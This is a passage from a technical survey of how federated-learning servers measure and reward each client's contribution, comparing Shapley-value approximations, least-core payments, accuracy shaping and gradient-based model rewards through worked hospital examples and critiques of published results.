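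*Linearity*, or additivity, applies when the value has several parts. If a federation measures value as accuracy on tumours plus accuracy on fractures, a hospital's total score must equal its tumour score plus its fracture score.

Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, consider linearity to have little practical relevance in federated learning, because clients' updates interact and their contributions are not independent. But the axiom is about adding value functions together, so it holds however much the clients interact. Linearity also matters because the scaled standalone and leave-one-out rules satisfy the other three axioms too. A federation that does not require linearity therefore has no axiomatic reason to give A 12.33 points instead of 14.4 or 7.2.

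### Cutting the cost of the calculation

An exact calculation requires the value of every group of clients, and n clients can form 2^n groups, counting the empty one. Three hospitals would require seven training runs, ten would require 1,023, and twenty more than a million.

Servers can avoid this by reusing the updates that clients send during ordinary training. The method repeats four steps in every round.

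1. The server keeps a copy of each client's update.
2. For each group, it averages only that group's updates and adds them to the current model. The result approximates the model that the group would have produced in that round.
3. It tests all these models on held-out examples and calculates each client's Shapley value for the round.
4. It adds the round's scores to the running totals, which is where linearity becomes useful.

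The server still tests 2^n models per round, but a test takes far less time than a training run. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues compared the method with Shapley values obtained by retraining a model for every possible subset of the nine clients, on three medical image datasets and one of photographs. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the clients in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Reusing updates gave a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on every dataset, while leave-one-out value gave between 0.48 and 0.75. They also rescaled each set of scores to an average of 1 and measured its distance from the retrained values, which was 0.02 to 0.19 for reused updates and 1.4 to 1.9 for leave-one-out value.

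Sampling can cut the number of tests for n clients from the order of 2^n to the order of n log² n with a controllable error, according to *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026). Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) describe a widely used version, Guided Truncated Gradient Shapley (GTG), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*. GTG skips rounds in which the model hardly improves, samples only some of the possible joining orders, and stops working through an order once further clients add almost nothing. It chooses the orders so that every client appears equally often near the front.

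HGS-Shapley, a hierarchical method from *Rewarding the Heroes* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026), is faster still. It compresses each client's update to one or two thousand numbers using a random projection that roughly preserves the distances between updates. It then groups clients with similar updates into about √n clusters, estimates a Shapley value for each cluster from 50 random joining orders, and divides each cluster's credit among its members. The table compares it with the alternatives on a set of photographs and a set of chest X-rays.

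| Method | 16 clients, photographs: rank correlation | Run time | 100 simulated hospitals, X-rays: rank correlation | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 1.000 | 18,500 s | not feasible | – |
| Sampling 10,000 joining orders | – | – | 0.990 | 19,200 s |
| GTG | 0.810 | 12.4 s | 0.782 | 310.5 s |
| HGS-Shapley | 0.985 | 0.5 s | 0.965 | 14.2 s |

The speed is impressive, but the accuracy figures leave out any error introduced by reusing updates. The exact calculation covered 65,536 groups in 18,500 seconds, or about 0.3 seconds per group, which is far too little time to train a model for each. Its scores are therefore exact only for reused updates. Nobody can calculate exact values for 100 hospitals, so the reference there must itself be an estimate.

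The bigger concern is how HGS-Shapley divides credit within a cluster, where it doesn't use Shapley values as it does between clusters. Instead, a client's share grows exponentially with how well its update matches the direction that would most improve the model on the server's test data. In the experiments' settings, a moderate gap of 0.25 in this match gives one client 148 times the credit of another. Cheng and colleagues present this as a way to reward outstanding clients. It may help rank clients or spot saboteurs, but if the scores set pay, a hospital whose data were only somewhat less useful than its neighbour's would have good reason to object.

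### Scores that change when nothing about the data has

A client's score depends not only on its data but also on how the server combines updates. The server can average them, average them with momentum from earlier rounds, take their median, or discard those that look suspicious. Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, simulated more than 20,000 federations of three or five clients, using eight such rules and scoring clients from reused updates. No rule consistently gave the most accurate scores. When clients had very different amounts of data, rewards were off by more than 10% on average even under the best rules.

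When the datasets were almost the same size, dividing the reward equally came closer to each client's share of the data than any of the Shapley scores did. A federation of similar hospitals could therefore do better with equal shares than with Shapley scores. Share of the data is a reasonable standard in these tests because the clients' data differed in amount but hardly in kind.

Pejo and colleagues found similar distortions with rules designed to handle uneven data or defend against sabotage. One of these rules, Krum, replaces the average with the single update closest to its neighbours, so it is unsurprising that its contribution scores were especially poor in the 2024 simulations. Pejo and colleagues also showed that a client can craft updates that raise its own score or lower a rival's.

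The choice of rule could cause conflict. Once the hospitals know that one rule gives A more and another gives C more, each has a reason to lobby for the rule that gives it the most. *FEDRANDOM* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) proposes that the server pick one of five aggregation rules at random in each round, repeat the whole federation many times (30 in the experiments), and give each client its average score.

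Scores from these randomised runs varied at most a quarter as much as those from eight fixed rules. In several tests on photographs, a client's share of the reward varied by five to seven percentage points between fixed rules and by about one point or less between randomised runs. The average was also closer to the clients' shares of the data in 85% of 324 scenarios.

Part of that stability comes from the design, because every randomised run blends the same five rules and the blends resemble one another. A stable score can still be wrong if all five rules undervalue the same client. The method also needs a lot of computing. Geimer and colleagues argue that institutions have the computers for it, but running 30 federations instead of one would be hard for hospitals that struggle to keep a single run from crashing.

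### Clients with rare data

Some scoring methods use no test set and instead compare each client's update with the average update, giving high scores to clients whose updates point in the same direction. This takes little computation, but it penalises clients with unusual data. Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues (2026), in *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning*, call the holders of rare and informative classes *Mavericks*, and observe that their updates look atypical because nobody else has such data. In the nine-client tests by Jaramillo Velez and colleagues, the average rank correlation between these similarity scores and Shapley values ranged from 0.00 to 0.21, which makes the scores almost useless for ranking clients.

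C, the hospital with different patients, does much better under the Shapley value, which counts the 12 points that C adds to the others. But this depends on the test set. If the server tests the model on patients like those of A and B, C's data will add little to measured accuracy, and C's score will fall. Ukaye and colleagues note that a suitable test set may not exist, or that the available one may not represent the clients' data. Whoever assembles the test set therefore has a large influence on how much credit each hospital gets.

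The CELM method needs no test set. For each client's model and each class, such as a type of skin lesion, the server starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it to make the model's score for that class as high as possible. A model that has trained on many examples of the class can reach a higher score than one that has seen few. The server subtracts from each score a baseline measured on the shared model, then works out each client's share of the evidence for each class. A client's contribution is its average share over all classes.

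If there are ten classes and one client holds all the examples of the rarest, that client gets at least a tenth of the total credit, however few examples it has. This protects Mavericks, but it also treats every class as equally important, so a harmless rare condition counts as much as pneumonia. That may be wrong where the aim is to treat as many patients as possible.

### When the server cannot see individual updates

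Most of these methods require the server to inspect each client's update, which can reveal information about patients. Many federations therefore use *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic technique that lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. The server then cannot build a model for each group, so it cannot calculate Shapley values from reused updates.

One compromise is to score groups of clients rather than individuals. In *Transparent Contribution Evaluation for Secure Federated Learning on Blockchain* (2021), clients form random groups, and the server sees only each group's combined model and calculates Shapley values for the groups. Larger groups hide individual clients better but make the scores coarser, because all clients in a group get the same credit however much each contributed.

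Jaramillo Velez and colleagues keep each client's update hidden among the others. Each client knows its own update and the model before and after the round, so it can work out what the model would be with only its own update or with every update except its own. Their Fair-Private score averages the client's standalone gain and its leave-one-out value, then scales the averages to the right total. For hospitals A, B and C the averages are 12, 12 and 11, and scaling gives 12.34, 12.34 and 11.31. These are almost identical to the Shapley values, although with more clients the score leaves out far more groups. In the nine-client tests, the score's rank correlation with Shapley values computed by retraining was between 0.83 and 0.98.

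The drawback is that clients calculate and report their own scores, so they can inflate them. The team's second score, Everybody-Else, infers a client's contribution from what the other clients report about themselves. It ranked clients about as accurately as the Fair-Private score, but it breaks the null player axiom. In the team's example, a client that adds nothing to any group still receives 0.75 of the 3 available points. The team considers this a minor drawback in federated learning, where free-riders can disguise their updates anyway. For a federation mainly worried about members that contribute nothing, giving them a quarter of the credit seems a serious flaw.

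### Accuracy as one of several goods

All the scores so far treat accuracy, or a similar measure of error, as the only thing of value. A hospital might also want a model that tolerates blurred scans, resists deliberate tampering and treats men and women alike. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, scored simulated clients separately for their contribution to four properties of the model:

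- accuracy;
- reliability, or how rarely random noise in the input changes the prediction;
- resilience, or how rarely a deliberate attack turns a correct prediction into a wrong one;
- demographic parity, which requires the model to give a certain result equally often to members and non-members of a protected group.

With 20 clients, the rank correlation between a client's accuracy score and its score for any other property stayed between −0.08 and 0.08. A payment based on accuracy alone would therefore be almost unrelated to what clients contributed to the other properties. With four clients, the correlation was sometimes stronger. In one set of photographs it was negative, reaching −0.39 for resilience to attack, so clients that contributed more to accuracy tended to contribute less to resilience. Reliability and resilience scores were correlated with each other, at above 0.5 among four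 clients with dissimilar data.

The finding is suggestive, but some of the independence may come from noise. Most of the scores varied a lot between runs, which can make linked quantities look unrelated. Half the tests also gave every client the same mix of data, so there were few differences between clients to detect. The evidence on demographic parity is even weaker, because only one dataset, of census records, had a real protected characteristic (sex). For photographs, Pejo created an artificial group by turning 5% of the images grey.

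If the result holds up, a federation has to decide how much weight to give each property before it can divide the credit. Shapley values are linear, so if the hospitals give accuracy a weight of 70% and demographic parity a weight of 30%, a client's overall Shapley value is 0.7 times its accuracy score plus 0.3 times its parity score. The hospitals have to negotiate the weights, and each will probably prefer weights that favour it.

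### Measuring improvement as a ratio

The ordinary Shapley value gives the same credit for raising a model's performance from 10% to 20% as for raising it from 80% to 90%. Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, argue that doubling a weak model's performance may deserve more credit. They replace the difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) with the relative gain v(S ∪ {i}) / v(S) − 1, and set this gain to zero when the client joins first, since there is nothing to divide by. They then average over all joining orders as usual.

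The rule protects clients that greatly improve weak groups. In a simulation with seven participants whose combined value was the square root of their total data, the smallest participants received more than under the ordinary Shapley value and the largest slightly less. Filter and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies the same kinds of conditions as the ordinary Shapley value when the reward is a model whose quality depends on the client's score. For example, clients that add nothing to others get nothing, and clients that add more get more. More than one way of measuring contribution can therefore satisfy such conditions.

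They also expect the rule to give less credit for redundant data, but it can give more, as it does with the three hospitals. A raises C's gain from 10 points to 32, and this 220% increase dominates A's average. A and B each score 0.442 and C scores 0.367, so the two hospitals with overlapping data now each get 20% more than C, compared with 9% more under the ordinary rule. C loses out because its standalone gain is small, so hospitals that join it are credited with large percentage increases.

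Ignoring the first client to join has another odd effect. In a federation of two hospitals with identical data, the first to join would get no credit and the second would add nothing, so both would score zero. The ordinary Shapley value would give each half the credit.

### Dividing the credit so that no group leaves

The Shapley value does not ensure that clients stay. A gets 12.33 points but could have 20 alone, and B and C get 23.67 together but could have 32. If the points stood for income that A alone, or B and C together, could also earn separately, all three would have reason to leave.

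In game theory, the *core* is the set of divisions that give every group at least what it could earn by itself. Here the core is empty. The three pairs would need at least 24, 32 and 32 points, or 88 in total. But each hospital belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' shares always add up to twice the 36 points being divided, or 72.

The *least core* accepts that some groups will fall short and makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. Ni and colleagues calculate it with a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation. It looks for payments x_i and the smallest ε that satisfy two conditions:

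- the payments add up to v(N), the value of the full federation;
- for every group S, the members' payments add up to at least v(S) − ε.

In the example, if no group falls more than ε points short, A gets at least 20 − ε and B and C together get at least 32 − ε. These amounts fit into 36 points only if ε is at least 8. Swapping A and B in the argument gives the same limit, so the only division that achieves it is 12 points each. The largest shortfall is then 8 points, compared with 8.33 under the Shapley value.

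The least core protects the federation against groups with good alternatives. In the network-attack simulation, the cloud provider and the university scored 0.49 and 0.46 alone but 0.70 together, on a scale from 0 to 1, so they could credibly leave as a pair. The least core gave the university more than leave-one-out value did. The bank scored only 0.28 alone and got less, although the full model lost more without the bank than without the university. A client with unusual data and no one to leave with can therefore do badly under this rule.

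A second case from Ni and colleagues also shows how much the least core depends on outside options. Three units held different information about the same heart patients. They could detect 50%, 61% and 82% of cases alone, and 86% together. The least core divided the combined result of 0.857 into shares of 0.143, 0.250 and 0.464, while the Shapley value gave 0.179, 0.250 and 0.429. Ni and colleagues conclude that the least core rewards the cardiology unit, the strongest of the three, for being indispensable. But each least-core share is the unit's standalone result minus 0.357, so in this case the rule rewards what a unit could do without the others.

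The calculation also needs the value of every group. To save work, the team stops enlarging a group once a new member adds little or the group is nearly as good as the full federation. With 16 clients, this cut the number of models from 65,534 to 97. But the clients were made by dividing each of the four organisations into four equal parts, so they contained much more duplication than a real federation probably would.

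Whether a hospital would gain by leaving also depends on what the points represent. Filter and colleagues stress that a model, unlike money, can be copied for free. If all three hospitals receive the full model, each gains 36 points and none could do better by leaving. The empty core is a problem only when the reward has to be split, as with a prize or licence fees.

### Three tests of a proportional reward

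Once a federation has scores and rewards, it needs a way to check whether the two match. Researchers use "proportional" for at least three different standards.

The strictest definition is *equal reward per unit of contribution*. If one client contributes twice as much as another, it must receive twice as much. *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning* (2021) suggests checking this with Jain's index, a measure from computer networking. Let x_i be client i's reward divided by its contribution. For n clients, the index is (Σ x_i)² / (n × Σ x_i²), which equals 1 when every client gets the same reward per unit and falls towards 1/n when one client's reward per unit far exceeds everyone else's.

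The weakest standard is *more reward for more contribution*. It requires only that rewards rank clients in the same order as their contributions, so a client that contributes a hundred times as much as another may receive slightly more.

The most common standard of fairness in experiments is a high Pearson correlation between contributions and rewards, a measure of how close the points lie to a straight line. *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* (2020) compares the accuracy each client could reach alone with the accuracy of the model it finally receives. Xu and Lyu use the same measure and show that, for contributions of 1, 2 and 10, the correlation is 0.91 if the rewards are 2, 3 and 4, and exactly 1 if they are 2, 4 and 20. They conclude that the correlation captures proportionality.

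But the correlation is also exactly 1 if the rewards are 102, 104 and 120, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves it unchanged. Suppose three hospitals contribute 10, 20 and 30 and receive models with accuracies of 91%, 92% and 93%:

Correlation: [(−10)(−1) + (0)(0) + (10)(1)] / √(200 × 2) = 20 / 20 = 1.

Reward per unit of contribution: 91/10 = 9.1, 92/20 = 4.6, 93/30 = 3.1.

The correlation is perfect, yet the smallest contributor gets almost three times as much per unit of contribution as the largest. *FedSAC* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which contributions of 1, 9 and 11 earn rewards of 99, 99.2 and 99.3. The correlation is 0.99, but Jain's index is only 0.47. A high but imperfect correlation does not guarantee that larger contributors get larger rewards. If the rewards for those contributions were 1, 9.1 and 9.0, the correlation would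 be 0.98, although the largest contributor would receive less than the second largest.

Wang and colleagues keep the correlation but add limits. Each client's reward must exceed its contribution and stay below the midpoint between its contribution and the highest reward in the federation. In their example, the client that contributed 1 could receive at most about 50. The upper limit cannot apply to the client with the highest reward, because that client would have to receive less than it contributed. The limits also don't produce equal reward per unit of contribution, because they allow every other client a wide range of rewards.

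Researchers also use the correlation to judge the scores themselves. *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning* and the survey by Mukhtiar and colleagues describe methods as fairer when their scores correlate more closely with true Shapley values. Here too, the correlation doesn't reveal an error that shifts every score by the same amount. If a method gave A, B and C scores of 2.33, 2.33 and 1.33 instead of 12.33, 12.33 and 11.33, the correlation would be perfect, but C's share of the prize would fall from 31% to 22%.

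The result also depends on how researchers define contribution. Xu and Lyu use standalone accuracy because it does not depend on the training method, so different methods are easy to compare. C contributes half as much as A by that measure, so a scheme that rewarded C half as much would pass even the strictest of the three tests. The same scheme would fail all three tests if contribution were measured by leave-one-out value, because C then contributes three times as much as A.

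## Rewards in the form of a better model

Once a federation has measured what each client contributes, it can reward them with the model itself, giving the best version to the clients that contribute most and weaker versions to the rest. This needs no budget, because copies of a model cost almost nothing. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons to prefer model rewards to money. Hospitals mainly want better predictions, a joint project may have no revenue to share, and entry fees would shut out institutions that have valuable data but little funding.

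### What happens when everyone gets the same model

*Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, by Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, proves that if every client receives the model trained on everyone's data, only the client with the lowest cost per data point contributes, and it contributes no more than it would have collected alone. They call this catastrophic free-riding.

The theorem assumes that all clients have the same kind of data and that client i pays a fixed cost c_i per data point. A client's utility is the accuracy of its model minus the cost of its data. Accuracy rises with the amount of data m, but with diminishing returns.

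1. A client working alone collects data until one more point would improve accuracy by less than it costs. Call this amount m_i*.
2. The cheaper a client's data, the longer it pays to go on collecting, so the client with the lowest cost has the largest m_i*.
3. In a federation that shares equally, the value of one more point depends only on the total so far. Client i wants that total to reach m_i* and does not mind who supplies the data.
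4. The total settles at the cheapest client's m_i*. If it were lower, that client would gain by adding data. If it were higher, the last point would be worth less than it cost, and whoever collected it would gain by cutting back.
5. At this total, every client with a higher cost already has more data than it would have paid for, so it contributes nothing.

For example, let accuracy be a(m) = 0.95 − 2/√m, a simplified form of a standard theoretical bound. Three hospitals pay 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004 per scan. Alone, they would label 100, 63 and 40 scans and reach accuracies of 0.75, 0.70 and 0.63. In a federation, the first hospital still labels 100 scans and the other two label none. All three reach an accuracy of 0.75, so the first hospital gains nothing by joining.

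Suppose that ten identical hospitals each pay 0.001 per scan. Alone, each would label 100 scans, reach an accuracy of 0.75, spend 0.10 and have a utility of 0.65. Together they still label only 100 scans. The theorem does not determine how they divide the work, but if they split it evenly, each labels 10 scans and has a utility of 0.74. The hospitals save on labelling, but their patients get a model no better than one hospital would have built alone.

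The outcome is worse for hard problems. If a scan cost 0.04, a hospital working alone would have negative utility however many scans it labeled, so it would label none. The federation would label none either, because its total equals what its lowest-cost member would collect alone.

### Accuracy shaping

Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan propose accuracy shaping, in which the server announces in advance how the accuracy of the model each client receives will depend on that client's contribution.

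- Up to m_i*, the amount the client would collect anyway, it receives a model trained only on its own data, with accuracy a(m_i).
- Beyond m_i*, accuracy rises in a straight line, a(m_i*) + (c_i + ε)(m_i − m_i*), where ε is a small positive number. Each further point therefore brings slightly more accuracy than it costs.
- At a threshold m_i^max, the straight line reaches the accuracy of the model trained on everyone's data. From there on, the client receives that model.

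In the ten-hospital example, a hospital gets no help for its first 100 scans and then about 0.001 of accuracy for each extra scan. The threshold, where 0.75 + 0.001(m − 100) equals 0.95 − 2/√(10m), is about 261 scans. If the others label 261 scans each, a hospital that stops at 100 has a utility of 0.65, and each further scan up to 261 raises it by ε. One more scan would add less than 0.00001 to accuracy and cost 0.001. So each hospital labels about 261 scans, giving the federation about 2,600 scans and an accuracy of 0.91.

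If a hospital stopped at 200 scans, the server would give it a model degraded to an accuracy of 0.85, although the pooled data could support 0.91. At equilibrium no hospital stops there, so every hospital receives the full model.

Accuracy shaping can also get hospitals to label data for the hard problem. At a cost of 0.04 per scan, ten hospitals would label about 20 scans each and reach an accuracy of 0.81. But labelling nothing is also an equilibrium, because the server has nothing to offer the first hospital to start. The server can avoid this by committing some data of its own.

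The threat works only if clients believe it, and the analysis assumes that the server follows its announced rule. Once the hospitals have contributed, giving the full model to one that fell short would not hurt the others, and a public network would be under heavy pressure to do so. Hospitals that expected this would go back to free-riding. The incentive is also weak. With ε close to zero, a hospital is nearly indifferent between labeling 100 scans and 261, so a small fixed cost or a staffing problem could change its decision.

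The server must also know each client's costs and the accuracy curve, and every data point must be worth the same. The paper warns that different kinds of data could change the results, and hospitals' data do differ. It also extends the rule to costs the server cannot verify, a standard problem in contract theory.

### Is it fair to turn the whole surplus into data?

Accuracy shaping leaves each of the ten hospitals with a utility of 0.65, the same as it would have alone. The table compares this with the alternatives.

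| Arrangement | Scans per hospital | Total scans | Accuracy | Utility per hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 100 | – | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Equal sharing, work divided evenly | 10 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Social optimum | 46 | 464 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy shaping, ε near zero | 261 | 2,608 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy shaping, 0.002 of accuracy per extra scan | 176 | 1,762 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

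Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan acknowledge that clients receive none of the surplus from working together, because it all goes into extra data and so to the people who use the model. They add that clients with lower costs still get higher utility, which preserves the incentive to find cheaper ways of collecting data. They call this incentive compatibility, although the term usually refers to truthful reporting.

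The rule gives every hospital the same model, which treats them equally in one sense but fails contribution fairness. With costs of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004, the three hospitals in the earlier example would label about 205, 141 and 95 scans, and all would get a model with an accuracy of 0.855. The first would label more than twice as many scans as the third for the same reward.

None of the three hospitals has a reason to choose the rule over equal sharing. The hospital with the lowest costs has a utility of 0.65 under both, while the utilities of the other two fall from 0.75 to 0.57 and 0.47. An outside body would therefore have to impose the rule. The paper's example is a government that requires makers of self-driving cars to share data.

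Whether such a body would be right depends on who else benefits from the model. If a hospital's utility already counts everything the model does for patients, the ten hospitals are labelling more than five times as many scans as they should. The extra work may be worthwhile if many other people will rely on the model. Going from the social optimum to accuracy shaping raises accuracy by 0.054 and lowers the hospitals' total utility by 1.6, so outsiders would have to value accuracy about three times as highly as all ten hospitals together to justify the change. This is plausible for a cancer model that a whole country will use, but not for a tool that only the members use.

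The server can also offer a larger reward. If it offers 0.002 of accuracy per extra scan instead of just over 0.001, accuracy falls by less than one percentage point and each hospital's utility rises to 0.73. But however much the server offers, the rule gives nothing for the first 100 scans, so the ten hospitals always label at least 1,000 between them, more than twice the social optimum.

### Model rewards based on the Shapley value

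Accuracy shaping is designed to make clients produce data, while other researchers take the data clients already have as given and ask what model each client deserves. One such scheme, by Sim and colleagues, is not strictly federated learning because a trusted central party collects everyone's data, but later federated schemes borrow its ideas.

The central party values a group's data by information gain, which is how much the data reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. This avoids the need for a shared test set, which members may never agree on. In the team's example, one private hospital cares most about predictions for women and another about predictions for young patients. From the group values, the central party calculates each member's Shapley value φ_i and sets the value of its model to

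r_i = v(N) × (φ_i / φ_max)^ρ,

where v(N) is the value of everyone's data together, φ_max is the largest Shapley value, and the members choose ρ between 0 and 1. The member with the largest Shapley value always gets the best possible model. If ρ is 1, the other rewards are proportional to the Shapley values, and if ρ is 0, everyone gets the best model.

Proportional rewards can give members a reason to leave. Suppose two parties' data are worth 7 and 5 separately and 8 together. Their Shapley values are 5 and 3. With ρ = 1, the first party gets a model worth 8 and the second gets one worth 4.8, less than the 5 it could have had alone. Any ρ up to 0.92 gives the second party at least 5, and ρ = 0.5 raises its reward to 6.2. Sim and colleagues calculate a similar limit on ρ, below which no group could do better by leaving together.

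Hospitals A, B and C from the previous section would all stay whether they each received the full model or graded rewards. With ρ = 1, A and B each get a model worth 36 points, and C, whose Shapley value is slightly lower, gets one worth 33.1. B and C could reach only 32 points together, so they have no reason to leave.

To produce a weaker model, the central party trains each member's model on that member's own data, unchanged, and on the other members' recorded outcomes with noise added. The model has the full value v(N) with no noise and only the value of the member's own data with unlimited noise, so the central party searches for the amount of noise that produces the intended value in between. A member cannot improve its model afterwards by retraining on its own data, because the model has already been trained on them.

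In the main test, three parties each had 250 artificial data points. The first party's points covered the whole range of one input, while the other two parties' points each covered a different half. The Shapley values were 34.6, 29.2 and 30.8. Every party got a better model than it could have trained alone, even at ρ = 1. But ρ had to be lowered to remove the second and third parties' incentive to form their own group.

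The team also divided records of 442 diabetes patients and a set of house prices among three parties. In about 15% of these cases, a party's reward model predicted worse than a model trained on its own data, even though the reward model had the higher information gain. Sometimes a party with a smaller Shapley value got better predictions than one with a larger value. In a test with ten parties and ρ = 0.5, most parties predicted about as well as the best one, probably because the model did not need all the data, and adding noise to surplus data withholds very little.

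### Sending back only part of each update

In federated learning the server has no data to add noise to, but it can control what it sends back. *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* introduced CFFL, a scheme that does this in every round.

1. Each client uploads its update, or just the largest entries in it.
2. The server tests the effect of each update on a validation set and turns the resulting accuracy into a reputation. The formula exaggerates differences. With five clients, one whose accuracy is 25% above average gets a reputation about 36% above average.
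3. The server averages this reputation with the client's earlier one and permanently removes clients that fall below a threshold.
4. Each client downloads a share of the combined update that grows with its reputation, starting with the largest entries, and adds it to its own update.

In CFFL, clients with poor reputations miss part of every update, so their models drift away from the best one. In tests on handwritten digits and census records, clients held very different amounts of data. The correlation between the accuracy clients could reach alone and the accuracy they received was above 0.96 for digits and between 0.80 and 0.99 for census records. Early in training, CFFL excluded a free-rider that uploaded random numbers.

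The table shows the accuracy of the best client's model in each test.

| Test | Alone | Federated averaging | CFFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 clients | 90.30% | 93.62% | 91.83% |
| Digits, 10 clients | 90.88% | 95.32% | 93.00% |
| Digits, 20 clients | 90.64% | 96.26% | 93.25% |
| Census, 5 clients | 81.93% | 82.58% | 81.96% |
| Census, 10 clients | 82.31% | 83.14% | 82.63% |
| Census, 20 clients | 82.07% | 83.16% | 82.72% |

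In all six tests, CFFL gave its best client a worse model than federated averaging did. With five clients and census records, that client gained 0.03 percentage points from joining. A large bank would therefore get a better model from federated averaging, which the researchers consider unfair. CFFL's only advantage for the bank is that smaller rivals fall further behind, which may matter to a bank but should not matter to a hospital.

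Two of the same researchers, Xu and Lyu, then designed RFFL, which needs no validation set. A client's reputation depends on how closely the direction of its update matches that of the combined update, and the server withholds entries in much the same way. As the previous section described, such scores penalise clients with rare data.

When Xu and Lyu retested CFFL, it did far worse. Ten clients each had the same number of digit images, but the number of different digits in those images ranged from one to ten. The clients' average accuracy was 34% under CFFL and 53% when they trained alone, and the best client's accuracy was 44% instead of 92%. The correlation used to measure fairness was still 0.81. A scheme can therefore look fair by this measure while giving its clients worse models than they would get by training alone.

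RFFL averaged 73% in the same test, compared with 53% for federated averaging. This comparison is hard to trust because federated averaging normally gives every client the same model, but here its best client reached 93%. Both its average and its best result were almost exactly what the clients achieved alone, so the clients in the baseline seem to have shared very little.

RFFL removed free-riders within five rounds. It was less reliable against clients that deliberately labelled images of 1 as 7, because most of their work was still useful. When eleven such clients joined ten honest ones, the system tended to expel the honest clients. The expelled clients kept training alone and still had a high accuracy of 93.5%, so the scheme looks robust in the table of results.

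### CGSV and its setting for altruism

Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning*, built a more formal version known as CGSV. It defines a group's value as how closely its combined update matches the direction of everyone's, derives Shapley values from that, and approximates them by comparing each client's update with the total. The server keeps a running average of each client's score, r_i, and sends the client the largest entries of the combined update. The fraction it sends is

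tanh(β r_i) / max_j tanh(β r_j),

where tanh is a function that rises almost in proportion at first and then levels off at 1. The setting β, which the team calls altruism, controls how generous the server is to clients with low scores. As β grows without limit, everyone gets the whole update.

In one test, five clients had 600 digit images each, and three of them had wrong labels on 20%, 40% and 60% of their images. The server withheld on average 35%, 68% and 83% of each update from these three, but only 3.5% and 1.1% from the two clients with clean labels. Among the three, the more wrong labels a client had, the further its final model was from the server's. CGSV's extra calculations took at most 0.4 times as long as training, compared with up to 140 times for a method that calculated Shapley values from test accuracy.

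The team tried values of β from 1 to 2, which made little difference to average accuracy. It stayed between 73% and 75% in the test with uneven kinds of digit. The effect is small because the scores of all clients add up to 1, so with ten clients a typical score is about 0.1, where tanh is almost a straight line. A client with a score of 0.1, in a federation whose top score is 0.3, gets 34% of the update when β is 1 and 37% when β is 2. It would get 77% at β = 10, so the tested range covers only a small part of the choice between fairness and equality.

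### What makes the clients' models differ

*Re-examining Contribution Fairness in Federated Learning*, a University of Waterloo thesis, tests whether withholding entries produces these results. It reimplements CFFL and the approximate form of CGSV, runs both on four datasets, and then changes one component at a time.

The thesis finds that withholding entries has a marked effect mainly when the server withholds at least 70% of them. Below that level, clients end up with nearly identical models. Researchers originally designed the technique to compress updates without harming training, so sending only the largest entries preserves most of the benefit. In the five-client CGSV test, only the client with 60% wrong labels lost more than 70% of the update on average. The withholding itself may have had little effect on the other two, although the settings differed.

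Much of the difference between clients' models comes from clients keeping their own updates, a detail that most researchers treat as minor. In CFFL and RFFL, each client adds its own update to whatever the server sends, so a client with good data would have a good model even if the server sent everyone the same thing. Keeping local updates also inflates the measure of fairness, which is the correlation between clients' accuracy when training alone and their final accuracy. If clients ignored the server and trained alone, that correlation would be a perfect 1.

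The correlation can also stay high when the ranking is wrong, as the previous section showed. The thesis therefore proposes replacing it with two measures. *Kendall's τ* is the share of client pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Suppose four hospitals could reach accuracies of 50%, 80%, 81% and 82% alone and receive models with accuracies of 70%, 92.2%, 92.1% and 92.0%. The correlation is 0.998, but Kendall's τ is zero, because three pairs are right and three are wrong. The *Gini mean difference* is the average gap between two clients' accuracies, so it shows whether the models differ at all. Neither one measures whether the clients gained anything by joining.

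A more basic limitation is that the tests of CFFL, RFFL and CGSV all fix each client's data in advance, so no client can respond to the reward it expects by, for example, labelling more scans. The experiments can show that clients who contribute more are rewarded more, but not that the rewards lead clients to contribute more. As Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan note, the guarantees of such schemes depend on clients already being willing to contribute the data they have.

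### Narrower networks

Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar (2025) argue in *Aequa* that withholding entries is also unreliable because a client that contributes little may still receive valuable entries that came from a client that contributes a lot. Aequa instead uses a slimmable network, a neural network that still works, though less accurately, with only part of its width. A quarter-width model is part of the half-width model, which is part of the full one.

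In each local training step, a client updates the full network and a part of it with a randomly chosen width, so that the network becomes usable at every width. The server averages the results as in federated averaging. After training, the server gives each client a network whose width matches that client's contribution, measured by whatever score the federation prefers. The team proves that training converges and reports high accuracy and fair rewards on several standard datasets.

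Every client has to train the full network, so a free-rider could keep a copy of it instead of using the weaker model it receives as a reward. To prevent this, Aequa assumes that each client trains inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the owner cannot read. The reward therefore depends on hardware security at every hospital, which adds to the many technical arrangements a federation already needs.

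Aequa's allocation rule assumes that the available models vary enough in accuracy for every client to gain the same number of percentage points over what it could reach alone. Suppose one hospital could reach 80% accuracy alone, another 60%, and both together 85%. The stronger hospital would gain five points, so an equal gain would give the weaker one a model with 65% accuracy.

### Choosing partners

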